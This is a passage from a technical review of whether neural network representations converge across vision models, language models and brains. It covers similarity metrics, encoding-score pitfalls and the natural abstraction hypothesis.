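Koepke and colleagues also returned to the original 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours to check whether newer language models follow the trend. They evaluated 55 language models, including 19 from Huh and colleagues' study. For each of six benchmarks, they used only the 19 original models to fit a straight line predicting a model's similarity to DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied that line to the 36 newer models.

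The table gives R², the share of the variation in similarity that the line explains. A negative value means the line predicts the newer models' similarities less accurately than their average does.

| Benchmark | Original 19 models | 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
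| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend line from the original models still has some predictive value for the two benchmarks close to the models' original training task of predicting text, but it fails for the other four. Newer models that beat the strongest original model on those four were generally no more similar to DINOv2 than that model was, and the researchers conclude that the trend is levelling off. Excluding models with additional training for instructions or reasoning did not restore the trend. With calibrated CKA and RSA, the line failed on all six benchmarks, though CKA had shown only a weak trend among the original models.

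A negative R² doesn't prove that similarity has stopped rising, because the old line would also fail if similarity were rising more slowly. Herbst and colleagues' moderate correlation between MMLU results and similarity to DINOv3 would fit a slower rise. For GSM8K, the line explained only a third of the variation among the original models, so it was a weak basis for prediction. The researchers also kept the vision models fixed, using four sizes of DINOv2, whose own limitations restrict how similar a language model can become to them. They leave the case in which language and vision models improve together to future work.

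### Several captions for one image

Koepke and colleagues tested how the one-to-one pairing of images and captions affects the scores. They used one dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each real photograph. They began with one match per item and added the others one at a time.

Neighbour overlap fell about tenfold in both cases, from 0.119 to 0.012 with more images per prompt and from 0.110 to 0.008 with more captions per photograph. CKA and RSA hardly changed. For example, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added.

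Most of this fall comes from how the score works. Suppose a vision model correctly places all 12 images of a prompt close together. Each image's ten nearest neighbours are then other images of the same prompt. The language model has only one vector for that prompt, so its neighbours have to be other prompts. The two sets of neighbours do not overlap, even though both models have grouped the data sensibly.

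Koepke and colleagues accept that this is a flaw in the measure and not evidence of a real disagreement. They also tried a version that counts everything within a fixed distance of the query and treats all matches of one item as the same item, and it stayed stable. The result is mainly a reason for caution when comparing neighbour overlap between datasets, because the same two models can score much lower on a dataset with several captions per image. Real data contain many images with more than one caption, including about a quarter of those in the full Wikipedia collection.

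### Coarse and fine agreement on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues then asked what kind of structure images and text share. They used the ImageNet validation set, whose photographs belong to 1,000 labelled classes, and had Google's Gemini model write descriptions of each photograph at several lengths. The labels let them compare the arrangement of whole classes with the arrangement of images within a class.

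They needed a standard for a high score, so they measured how similar two good vision models are to each other. This gives a ceiling for each measure. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and expressed the results as a share of that ceiling:

- With CKA, similarity between images and text reached 83–92% of the ceiling.
- With RSA over all pairs of images, it reached 51–58%.
- With RSA calculated separately within each class, it reached 77–85%.

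CKA and rank-based RSA probably differ because CKA emphasizes high-variance directions. To test this explanation, the researchers reduced DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B to their few highest-variance directions and added the rest back step by step. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with only three directions in each model. It fell to 0.55 when all directions were present, while CKA fell by just 0.01. Those three directions contained only 27% and 31% of the two models' variance but accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

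Adding the remaining directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02 between two vision models and between two language models, so these directions contained more than noise. Each kind of model therefore has a consistent fine structure that the other kind doesn't match. A high CKA between a vision model and a language model can come almost entirely from a few broad distinctions.

Agreement within classes came closer to its ceiling than agreement over all images did, which does not fit neatly with Koepke and colleagues' claim that the gap is largest for the finest structure. When they averaged each class into a single point, RSA between images and text was 0.79, against a ceiling of 0.94 set by the least similar pair of vision models. That is about 84% of the ceiling, hardly better than the within-class percentage. Agreement fell furthest below its ceiling for the full ordering of distances, which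 mixes comparisons within and between classes.

Similarity between images and text rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Results were similar for the original 1,024 Wikipedia images. With the longest Gemini descriptions, RSA between images and text reached 0.64, while language models that read the same descriptions had an RSA of 0.92 or more with each other. The original Wikipedia captions lowered RSA even between language models, to 0.75 for one pair from different families. Noisy captions therefore partly explain the low scores in earlier tests.

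Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is "organizational," meaning that both kinds of model represent fine detail but arrange it differently. If so, a low score would not mean that either model lacks the detail, and a suitable decoder might still translate between them. The plateau doesn't fully establish this, because a 500-word description still leaves out much of what a photograph shows, and combining hundreds of words into one vector may discard some of what the description contains.

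### Which inputs are connected and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement also changes whether the measure depends on distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The contrast lacks a global score that ignores distances.

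They obtained one from the minimum spanning tree, the network of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, a computer goes through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair that is not yet connected, directly or through other inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of these links that two models' trees share. In the earlier four-point example, both trees consist of a–b, b–c and c–d, so the score is 1, although b and c are 2 apart in one model and 7 apart in the other.

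You et al. calculated this score for 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the same Wikipedia inputs and calibration as Gröger et al. Every pair scored above chance, and the overlap generally rose with model capability. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the overall pattern of connections.

They then required the models to agree on distance as well. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight between 0 and 1,

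w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ is stricter. The table shows how much of each score remained, and how much weight a link receives if its two lengths differ by 10%:

| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
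| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the strictness used in the last row, even a 1% difference in length removes nearly two-thirds of the weight, so the 6% there does not imply that there is almost no agreement. The three values for neighbour overlap are about what one would expect if the lengths differed by 17% on average. (If the logarithmic differences follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, the formula leaves 86%, 38% and 6%.) The distances of shared neighbours are therefore roughly similar in the two models but rarely almost equal. Some of that similarity is automatic, because a shared neighbour has to be close to the input in both models.

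The researchers note that the trend is more informative than the level. As τ became smaller, the rise in similarity with model capability flattened for both neighbours and trees. They found the same pattern with another definition of distance, based on the local spread of the points, and with 143 pairs of a video model and a language model. In these tests, stronger models were more alike in which inputs they grouped together, but showed much less sign of converging on exact distances.

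*From Plato to Aristotle* questions whether the tree measures global structure. The link from an input to its nearest neighbour is always in the tree, because it is the shortest link from that input to any other. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap with k = 1 therefore count many of the same links. For 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, about 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. This may also explain the correlation of 0.97 that You and colleagues found between tree overlap and ordinary neighbour overlap across their 204 pairs.

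Nearest-neighbour links made up 84–85% of each language model's tree, so a random selection of links would have given a figure close to 88%. The 88% therefore shows what the score consists of, but is little evidence of where the models agree.

The other links, which join separate groups of neighbours, are a better test of global structure. Their overlap was above chance in 93% of the pairs for middle layers and in all of them for the last layers, so the models do share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But each pair shared only about five of these links for the middle layers and 11 for the last. In the BLOOMZ family, the overlap did not rise with model size for the middle layers, and its rise for the last layers was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is therefore still unclear whether global connections converge.

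Two models might put all distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them, as in the earlier transformation that left every neighbour unchanged. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. A common scale and a constant shift accounted for 87% of the discrepancy in the middle layers and 83% in the last. Allowing any order-preserving curve explained at most about another 0.1%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about which pairs of inputs are closer together.

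### Does similarity carry over to other datasets?

Most of these results come from a few collections of everyday images and captions. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of collection matters, using 64 vision models and 23 image datasets, including general photographs, flowers, pets, aircraft, textures and medical images.

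For each dataset, they calculated linear CKA between every pair of models, which gives 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences between model pairs follow the same pattern on both datasets. The scores themselves could still differ, because halving every score on one dataset leaves the correlation unchanged.

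The average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so knowing which models are alike on one dataset is a useful but imperfect guide to which are alike on another. The similarity scores themselves varied considerably across datasets, more for pairs with medium average similarity than for pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar. Results on aircraft photographs and two medical datasets were the least consistent with the rest.

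The training objective made the biggest difference to consistency, while architecture and model size seemed less important. Models that had learned from images alone, without labels or captions, had the most consistent similarities. Similarities between models trained on captions and models trained on class labels were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, which may be of little use for images outside those categories. They can't fully separate the objective from the training data, though, because only the caption-trained models had learned from the largest collections.

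They also tested Huh and colleagues' idea that models that perform well should be alike. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no pairs of accurate models were dissimilar. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had a low CKA, possibly because models can classify varied photographs correctly in several ways, such as recognizing an object by its background, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular details. The relationship was also consistently weak on specialized datasets such as medical images.

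## Comparisons between neural networks and brains

Huh and colleagues extended the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to brains. They argued that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds, and that evolution adapted human vision to many of the tasks researchers train networks to do. If so, networks should become more like brains as they improve. This prediction is harder to test than similarity between two networks, because researchers can record only a small part of a brain's activity, and the recordings are noisy.

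### Noisy recordings and noise ceilings

A researcher can run a network on millions of images and read every neuron's activation exactly, but a person in a scanner can view far fewer images. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, which two of the studies below use, eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs over 32 to 40 sessions. Only 1,000 of the photographs were the same for everyone.

Brain recordings are incomplete. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of brain cells. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, which show when activity happens but only roughly where. Electrodes can record individual neurons, usually in animals, but only a small sample of those in an area. Murphy and colleagues replaced brain data with random numbers and found that having many voxels and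 few images inflates ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA).

The same image also produces a somewhat different recording each time a person sees it. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach, given how reliable the recording is. Suppose a voxel's response is the sum of independent noise and a part that repeats whenever the person sees the same image. If the responses to two viewings of the same images correlate at 0.25, the repeatable part accounts for 25% of the variance. A model that predicted this part perfectly would correlate with a single viewing at the ceiling of √0.25 = 0.5. Averaging three viewings would cut the noise variance to a third and raise the ceiling to 0.71.

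Researchers often divide a model's score by the ceiling, which in this example turns a correlation of 0.3 into 0.6. Two papers can therefore report very different numbers for the same prediction. If the ceiling is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can also change the result greatly.

### RSA and linear prediction

RSA is one of the two methods researchers usually use to compare networks with brains. A brain region takes the place of one of the networks.

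The alternative is to predict the brain's responses from the network's activations. Let X be the network's table of activations and Y the table of brain responses, with one row per image in each. A computer finds the table of weights W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Researchers fit the weights on some of the images, use them to predict the responses to the rest, and report the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. This is often called an encoding score.

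Unlike RSA and CKA, linear prediction can give different scores depending on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose a network has 100 independent directions of equal variance, and a brain region's responses, without noise, consist of ten of them. The network predicts the region perfectly, but the region explains only 10% of the network's variance, and linear CKA between the two is 0.32. A high encoding score therefore doesn't mean the network and the region are organized alike. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that researchers should choose a mapping that suits their question.

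### Whether better networks are more like brains

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) made an early and influential case for a link between performance and similarity to the brain. For some years, better image classifiers tended to predict brain activity better. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, scores on the Brain-Score benchmark rose with accuracy on ImageNet, but the trend levelled off among the most accurate models.

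*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The researchers tested 135 networks on data from two monkeys, using held-out images and dividing each score by the neuron's noise ceiling. Training networks to represent objects more as humans do partly fixed the problem, so the decline isn't an inevitable result of better performance.

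Networks downloaded from different developers vary in size, design and training data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training eight versions of one vision model, DINOv3. They used each version to predict fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG recordings of four people who had seen 22,500 images.

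- **Training.** The average correlation across fMRI voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, with 0.45 for the best voxel. It reached half its final value after about 2% of the training.
- **Size.** The average rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.
- **Data.** Three versions learned from 10 million images each. The one trained on ordinary photographs predicted brain activity better than those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells, although training improved all three.

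This is good evidence that each factor has an effect, because the researchers could change one at a time. But the effect of size was small, as a fiftyfold increase in parameters raised the correlation by only 0.011. The untrained network also reached a third of the trained network's average score. The 0.09 figure comes from a model with 7 billion parameters but is lower than the scores of all the smaller models in the size comparison, so averages from different parts of the paper may not be comparable.

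Raugel and colleagues also found that the model and the brain process information in a similar order. Early layers best predicted early visual areas and early MEG responses, while later layers best predicted more distant areas and later responses. During training, the model came to predict early visual areas first and prefrontal areas last. Because they tested only one family of models, this order may not hold for other designs.

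### Where people's brains agree

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, used RSA to compare people's brains with one another and with networks. They divided each hemisphere of the cortex into 180 regions and measured how similarly each region represented the same photographs across people. They also compared each region with 17 vision models and with 14 language models given captions of the photographs.

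Brain regions that were more similar across people were also more similar to the vision models. A power law relating the two similarity scores had an R² of 0.94, with R² values of 0.71 and 0.80 in two other fMRI datasets.

Differences in noise alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose the true similarity is the same in every region, and only the reliability of the recordings varies. The score between two people is then proportional to the reliability, because both recordings are noisy, while the score between a person and a network is proportional to the square root of the reliability, because only the person's recording is noisy. The two scores would therefore be related by an exact power law. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that reliability was only weakly related to agreement between people among the highest-scoring regions, but more strongly related across the whole cortex. Noise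 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it probably contributes to the close fit.

Agreement between people is not a strict ceiling for a network, because brain recordings contain measurement noise and a network's activations don't. In some regions with low scores, the vision models matched a person's brain better than other people's brains did, but this doesn't mean that the models were actually more similar to it.

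The language models matched a region at the side of the brain, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, better than the vision models did, but their scores in early visual areas were close to zero or negative. A negative score means that images close together in the brain region tend to be far apart in the language model. In the lateral region, the first layer's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the level that later layers reached. The researchers concluded that the match came mostly from which concepts the captions mention, and less from how the sentences combine them.

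Much of the agreement in that region depended on whether a photograph showed a person or an animal. Removing the dimension that best captured this distinction lowered agreement between participants by 30%, compared with 8% in early visual areas. Agreement also fell sharply for photographs without people or animals. A study using different images could therefore reach a different conclusion about the region.

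*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examines individual dimensions of networks' activity instead of whole layers. The researchers measured how well each dimension could be predicted from other networks and from fMRI responses. Dimensions that many networks shared tended to be predictable from brain activity too. The pattern held in every layer, network and person tested, and when the researchers matched dimensions one to one instead of using regression. This is stronger evidence for a common core than a single score for a whole layer, because it identifies which dimensions the similarity comes from.

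### Language models and the factors behind convergence

If the same pressures make networks resemble one another and the brain, then networks that are larger, or trained on more varied tasks or several kinds of data, should be more similar to the brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and judged qualitatively whether each supported these predictions, without running a new experiment or pooling the numerical results. Twenty-two of the studies used linear prediction.

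The evidence on whether larger models predict brain responses better is mixed. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that prediction accuracy grew with the logarithm of model size, and two other groups found that larger models did better. But a larger model usually has longer activation vectors, which give a regression more predictors. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions.

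The results for training on varied tasks are also mixed. Models trained to follow instructions scored 6% higher on average in one study, but another found no significant benefit after allowing for size. Training on several kinds of data has more consistent support, although one study found an advantage only in language and social areas, not in visual ones. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the literature generally supports the Platonic hypothesis. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, at least for size, because the study that controls most directly for width is evidence against it.

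### Different scores favour different models

Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) applied many similarity measures to several brain datasets and models. According to a later version of the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), the measures gave inconsistent results both within and across models, which undermined some earlier conclusions in the field. Soni and colleagues also found that researchers often chose a measure because others used it or it was mathematically elegant, rather than because it suited the problem.

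Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found the same kind of disagreement on a smaller scale. They trained recurrent networks with three architectures and three activation functions, then compared them with recordings from two areas of monkeys' brains. Which networks were most like the brain depended on the similarity score used, and so did whether the networks did better than baselines made by altering the brain data.

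A similarity score can also fail to distinguish between models. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks of different designs with human IT cortex, using 62 images of objects (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*). All nine matched IT well after training and after the weights of each network's components were fitted to the brain data. Either the differences in design don't affect how well a network matches IT, or 62 images and a flexible fit are not enough to reveal the effect.

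### What linear prediction rewards

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that high encoding scores can reflect general properties of regression more than similarity to the brain. Their main example is grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Some researchers had reported that networks develop similar cells when they learn to track their position from their own movements.

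Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, tested more than 11,000 networks trained to perform path integration. Most learned the task, but few developed anything like grid cells unless the researchers chose a training target designed to produce them. Yet an earlier study had concluded that networks of this general kind were excellent models of the part of the mouse brain that contains grid cells, because they accurately predicted recordings from it.

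In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that a network's prediction score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its effective dimension. Other groups had found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A network with a higher effective dimension supplies more independent signals, so a regression is more likely to find a combination that fits a given neuron. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to maximize it.

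Width alone does not have the same effect. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports no significant correlation between the number of features in a layer and scores for IT cortex. For V4, an earlier visual area, layers with more than 1,000 features did somewhat better. This doesn't contradict the result about effective dimension, because a layer can have thousands of features that vary in only a few directions.

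A high-dimensional network can't score well on new images merely by fitting noise, so its activations must contain information that predicts the brain's responses. Critics object that the activations may also contain much other information, which the regression can give little or no weight.

### Optimizing a score directly

Cloos and colleagues tested whether data could achieve a high similarity score without containing the information that matters for a task. They started with random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity to neural recordings from monkeys, optimizing one similarity score at a time. As the score rose, they checked how well a linear decoder could read the task variables from the artificial data. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a set of dots, and which of the two they had to attend to was one of the variables decoded.

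In that dataset, CKA and ordinary linear regression came close to their maximum of 1 while the decoder still did worse on it than on the real recordings. Even some versions of regression with held-out conditions and a penalty on large weights had this problem.

The threshold for a good score also varied with the measure and the dataset. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which the decoder could extract 90% of the task information in the recordings. For one dataset, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For a measure based on the Procrustes distance, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another.

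This happens because CKA emphasizes high-variance directions much more than the Procrustes score does. If noise replaces the weaker of two directions with variances of 9 and 1, CKA is still about 0.99, as in the earlier example, but the Procrustes score falls to 0.71 by the paper's formulas. Cloos and colleagues also found that, in the dataset they tested, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

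These results come from optimized noise rather than trained networks, so they show that a score can mislead but not how often it does in practice. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from trained networks in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They changed the weights in small steps along directions that barely affect the output, correcting any drift after each step. In vision transformers, this produced representations that differed more from the original network's than those of separately trained models with other designs and objectives did. A network's similarity to a brain could therefore change considerably while its behaviour stays almost the same, although ordinary training may never produce such networks.

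### Images that confound two features

Two systems can also get a high score by responding to different features that happen to occur together. Suppose half of the photographs in a study show animals on grass and the other half show cars on roads. System 1 responds only to the object and system 2 only to the background. Both systems sort the photographs into the same two groups, so the RSA score between them is 1.

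Mutual information has the same problem. On these photographs, the object determines the background, so the two systems share 1 bit. If the researchers add equal numbers of animals on roads and cars on grass, the object no longer predicts the background. The mutual information falls to zero, and so does the RSA score in a large set of images. The original score correctly described the systems' responses to the first set of photographs, but it did not show what each system had detected.

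Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, studied which visual features allow networks to predict the IT recordings used in Brain-Score. They concluded from a controlled experiment that how well a network predicts these recordings is not a good measure of its similarity to IT cortex.

Another difficulty is that the features with the most variance may not be the most important. *Representation biases* (2025), from Google DeepMind, examines networks that have to detect both simple features, such as whether a shape is a circle, and more complicated combinations of colour and texture. The two kinds of feature can account for very different amounts of the variance in a network's activity. RSA and regression give more weight to whichever kind accounts for more, so two systems could look similar because they share the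 simple features, even if they differ in the complicated ones.

### Stricter comparisons

Testing predictions on held-out images is now common, and it prevents a flexible regression from scoring well by fitting noise. But it doesn't remove a confound that the held-out images also contain. In the example above, system 2 would predict system 1 perfectly on any number of new photographs of animals on grass and cars on roads.

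To distinguish a network from a brain, researchers need images to which the two would respond differently, and they can generate such images with the network. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers used networks to design images meant to drive neurons' activity in a chosen way. Networks that predicted responses to natural images well varied widely in how well they could control the neurons. Control is a harder test because the generated images can combine features in ways that natural photographs don't.

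*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses the choice of mapping by treating a network as if it were another animal and using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's neurons to another's. The researchers also predict both the brain from the network and the network from the brain. The second prediction would reveal the mismatch in the earlier example of a network with 100 directions, because the brain region could predict only a tenth of the network's variance. However, this prediction may also fail simply because the researchers recorded too few neurons.

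Reporting several scores helps if the scores can fail in different ways. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla repeated their main analyses with rank correlations and CKA, and the results were consistent. This check is useful, but RSA and CKA are so closely related that their agreement adds little evidence. Linear prediction in both directions, or a Procrustes score, would be a more independent test.

### From a brain score to bits

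Noise makes the mutual information between a network and a brain recording finite, because a noisy recording doesn't fully identify the image. But the mutual information is still the same for a trained network and an untrained one if both keep the images distinct. When training raised Raugel and colleagues' average correlation from 0.03 to 0.09, it made more of the information shared with the brain available to a linear map, but the total need not have changed.

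An encoding score sets a minimum on the shared information. If a voxel's responses follow a bell curve, the Gaussian formula converts the correlation into that minimum, which is 0.16 bits for the best voxel in that study and 0.006 bits at the average correlation. Adding these values across all voxels would overstate the total, because neighbouring voxels often carry the same information.

The noise ceiling also limits how much shared information a comparison can demonstrate. If the repeatable part of the response and the noise are both normally distributed, a voxel with a correlation ceiling of 0.5 carries 0.21 bits of information about the image per viewing. A model with a correlation of 0.3 reaches 60% of the ceiling but demonstrates only 0.07 bits, about a third of the information available.

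Neither limit shows what the information is about. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, 65% of the photographs show a person or an animal, so knowing whether a photograph shows one provides at most 0.93 bits, whereas identifying one of the 1,000 photographs that everyone saw would take about 10 bits. Yet the dimension that mainly reflects whether a photograph shows a person or an animal accounted for almost a third of the agreement between people in the lateral region, where language models did best.

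## What a shared abstraction requires, and tests that come closer to it

A shared abstraction is a particular variable, such as the temperature of a gas or the kind of animal in a photograph. To show that two systems share one, researchers have to identify the variable and check that both systems encode it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in April 2021. The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effect on a thermometer depends on little more than its temperature. The second is that many kinds of learner will come to use these same low-dimensional summaries.

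If both claims are true, AI systems will learn roughly the concepts that people use, which would make AI alignment much simpler. Wentworth hoped to test the hypothesis by building an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and represent them in a standard format.

### Two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell gave the idea a precise form. They consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a variable Λ that a mind might use to explain how the parts are related. Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

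- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts share no further information: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy.** Each part by itself determines Λ: H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

In the approximate version, each of these quantities may be slightly above zero.

Suppose two cameras photograph the same animal, which is equally likely to be a dog or a cat. Each camera has its own lighting, with four equally likely levels that don't depend on the animal or on the other camera. A photograph therefore contains 1 bit about the animal and 2 bits about its lighting. Only one of these three candidates for Λ meets both conditions:

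| Candidate for Λ | Information the photographs still share once Λ is known | Uncertainty about Λ given photograph 1 | Uncertainty about Λ given photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The animal and the lighting in photograph 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

When an exact natural latent exists, its entropy equals the mutual information between the two parts, which is 1 bit here. But two parts can share information without having an exact natural latent, so mutual information above zero is not enough for a shared abstraction in this sense. An exact natural latent requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂, and the parts must be independent once its value is known. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 1.2 bits, but no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other.

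The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. If Λ is the first variable and Λ′ the second, the approximate version for two parts is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another proof using information theory. Intuitively, each part determines Λ′, so the parts have Λ′ in common. Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must include Λ′.

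Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias makes the two batches independent. The second batch almost determines which side won in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the formula above, any variable that makes the batches independent must therefore determine the winning side to within 0.058 bits, whatever else it contains. (Their general theorem gives a looser limit of 0.12 bits.)

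Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so each of them must determine hers.

This guarantee is limited because it holds even when Bob's variable is as large as the raw data. An untrained network that gives every photograph a different vector satisfies mediation, so its vectors also determine the natural latent. The theorem doesn't imply that the network has separated the latent from everything else in the photograph.

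### Objections to the theory

Critics have pointed out that the conditions depend only on the amount of information, not on how a system encodes it. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so one system's variable could determine another's without anyone being able to translate between them. Wentworth agreed and said encoding had become the main focus of his work.

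The definition also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so the side satisfies redundancy. But a physicist might describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the distance alone doesn't determine the side. Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world. The critics were not fully convinced, since the centre of mass is an ordinary choice in physics.

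They also objected that the theorems available in 2023 mostly described information that survives over infinite distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this point as well. The later theorem about natural latents partly answers the objection, because it applies to finite data and gives the size of the error.

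A larger gap is that no theorem shows that real learners use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that they do. They reason that a system that can pass on little information should tend to keep the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, and that one that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what many inputs share. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do this, and the critics complained that few had been done.

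### What the similarity scores test

Mediation and redundancy are conditions on two parts of the world, so a similarity score can't test either one if both networks receive the same part, such as the same photograph. If one network receives photographs and the other receives their captions, a score above the random-pairing baseline is evidence of shared information. It doesn't establish redundancy, which requires a variable that the photograph and the caption each determine almost completely.

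CCA comes closest to testing redundancy. A canonical correlation of 1 means that a weighted sum of one model's neurons matches a weighted sum of the other's for every input tested, up to shift and scale. If the match also holds for new inputs, that sum is a variable that either model's neurons determine. But researchers usually report an average of the correlations, which doesn't identify the variable. SVCCA and PWCCA have the same limitation, and SVCCA may discard the relevant direction before it computes the correlations.

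The other scores don't produce a candidate variable at all, and many different shared variables could lead to the same score.

Testing for mediation requires holding a candidate variable fixed and measuring the dependence that remains, which none of the scores does. Koepke and colleagues came closest by comparing images within a single ImageNet class, which holds the category fixed. They concluded that vision and language models agree about categories but organize the detail within them differently. This doesn't establish mediation, because two models can organize details differently and still share information about them.

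A few coarse categories can also produce a fairly high score, as in the earlier example, where 16 classes were enough for a neighbour overlap of 0.16. Such categories may be real abstractions, but the score doesn't identify them.

A low score can hide a perfect natural latent. Suppose photographs and captions share one binary variable, such as whether the animal is a dog, and are otherwise independent. Each network represents this variable along one direction with a variance of 0.1, and also has 100 private directions with a variance of 1. A linear decoder can read the shared variable from either network without error. But linear CKA is only

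0.1² / (100 × 1² + 0.1²) = 0.0001.

Neighbour overlap would be close to chance as well, because the private directions almost completely determine the distances.

### The Platonic results as support for natural abstractions

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They call this, along with successful communication between people and human-interpretable features in networks, "ample empirical evidence" of convergence. The survey by Lu and colleagues also cites Wentworth's 2021 post and the Platonic paper side by side. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the Platonic paper among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda.

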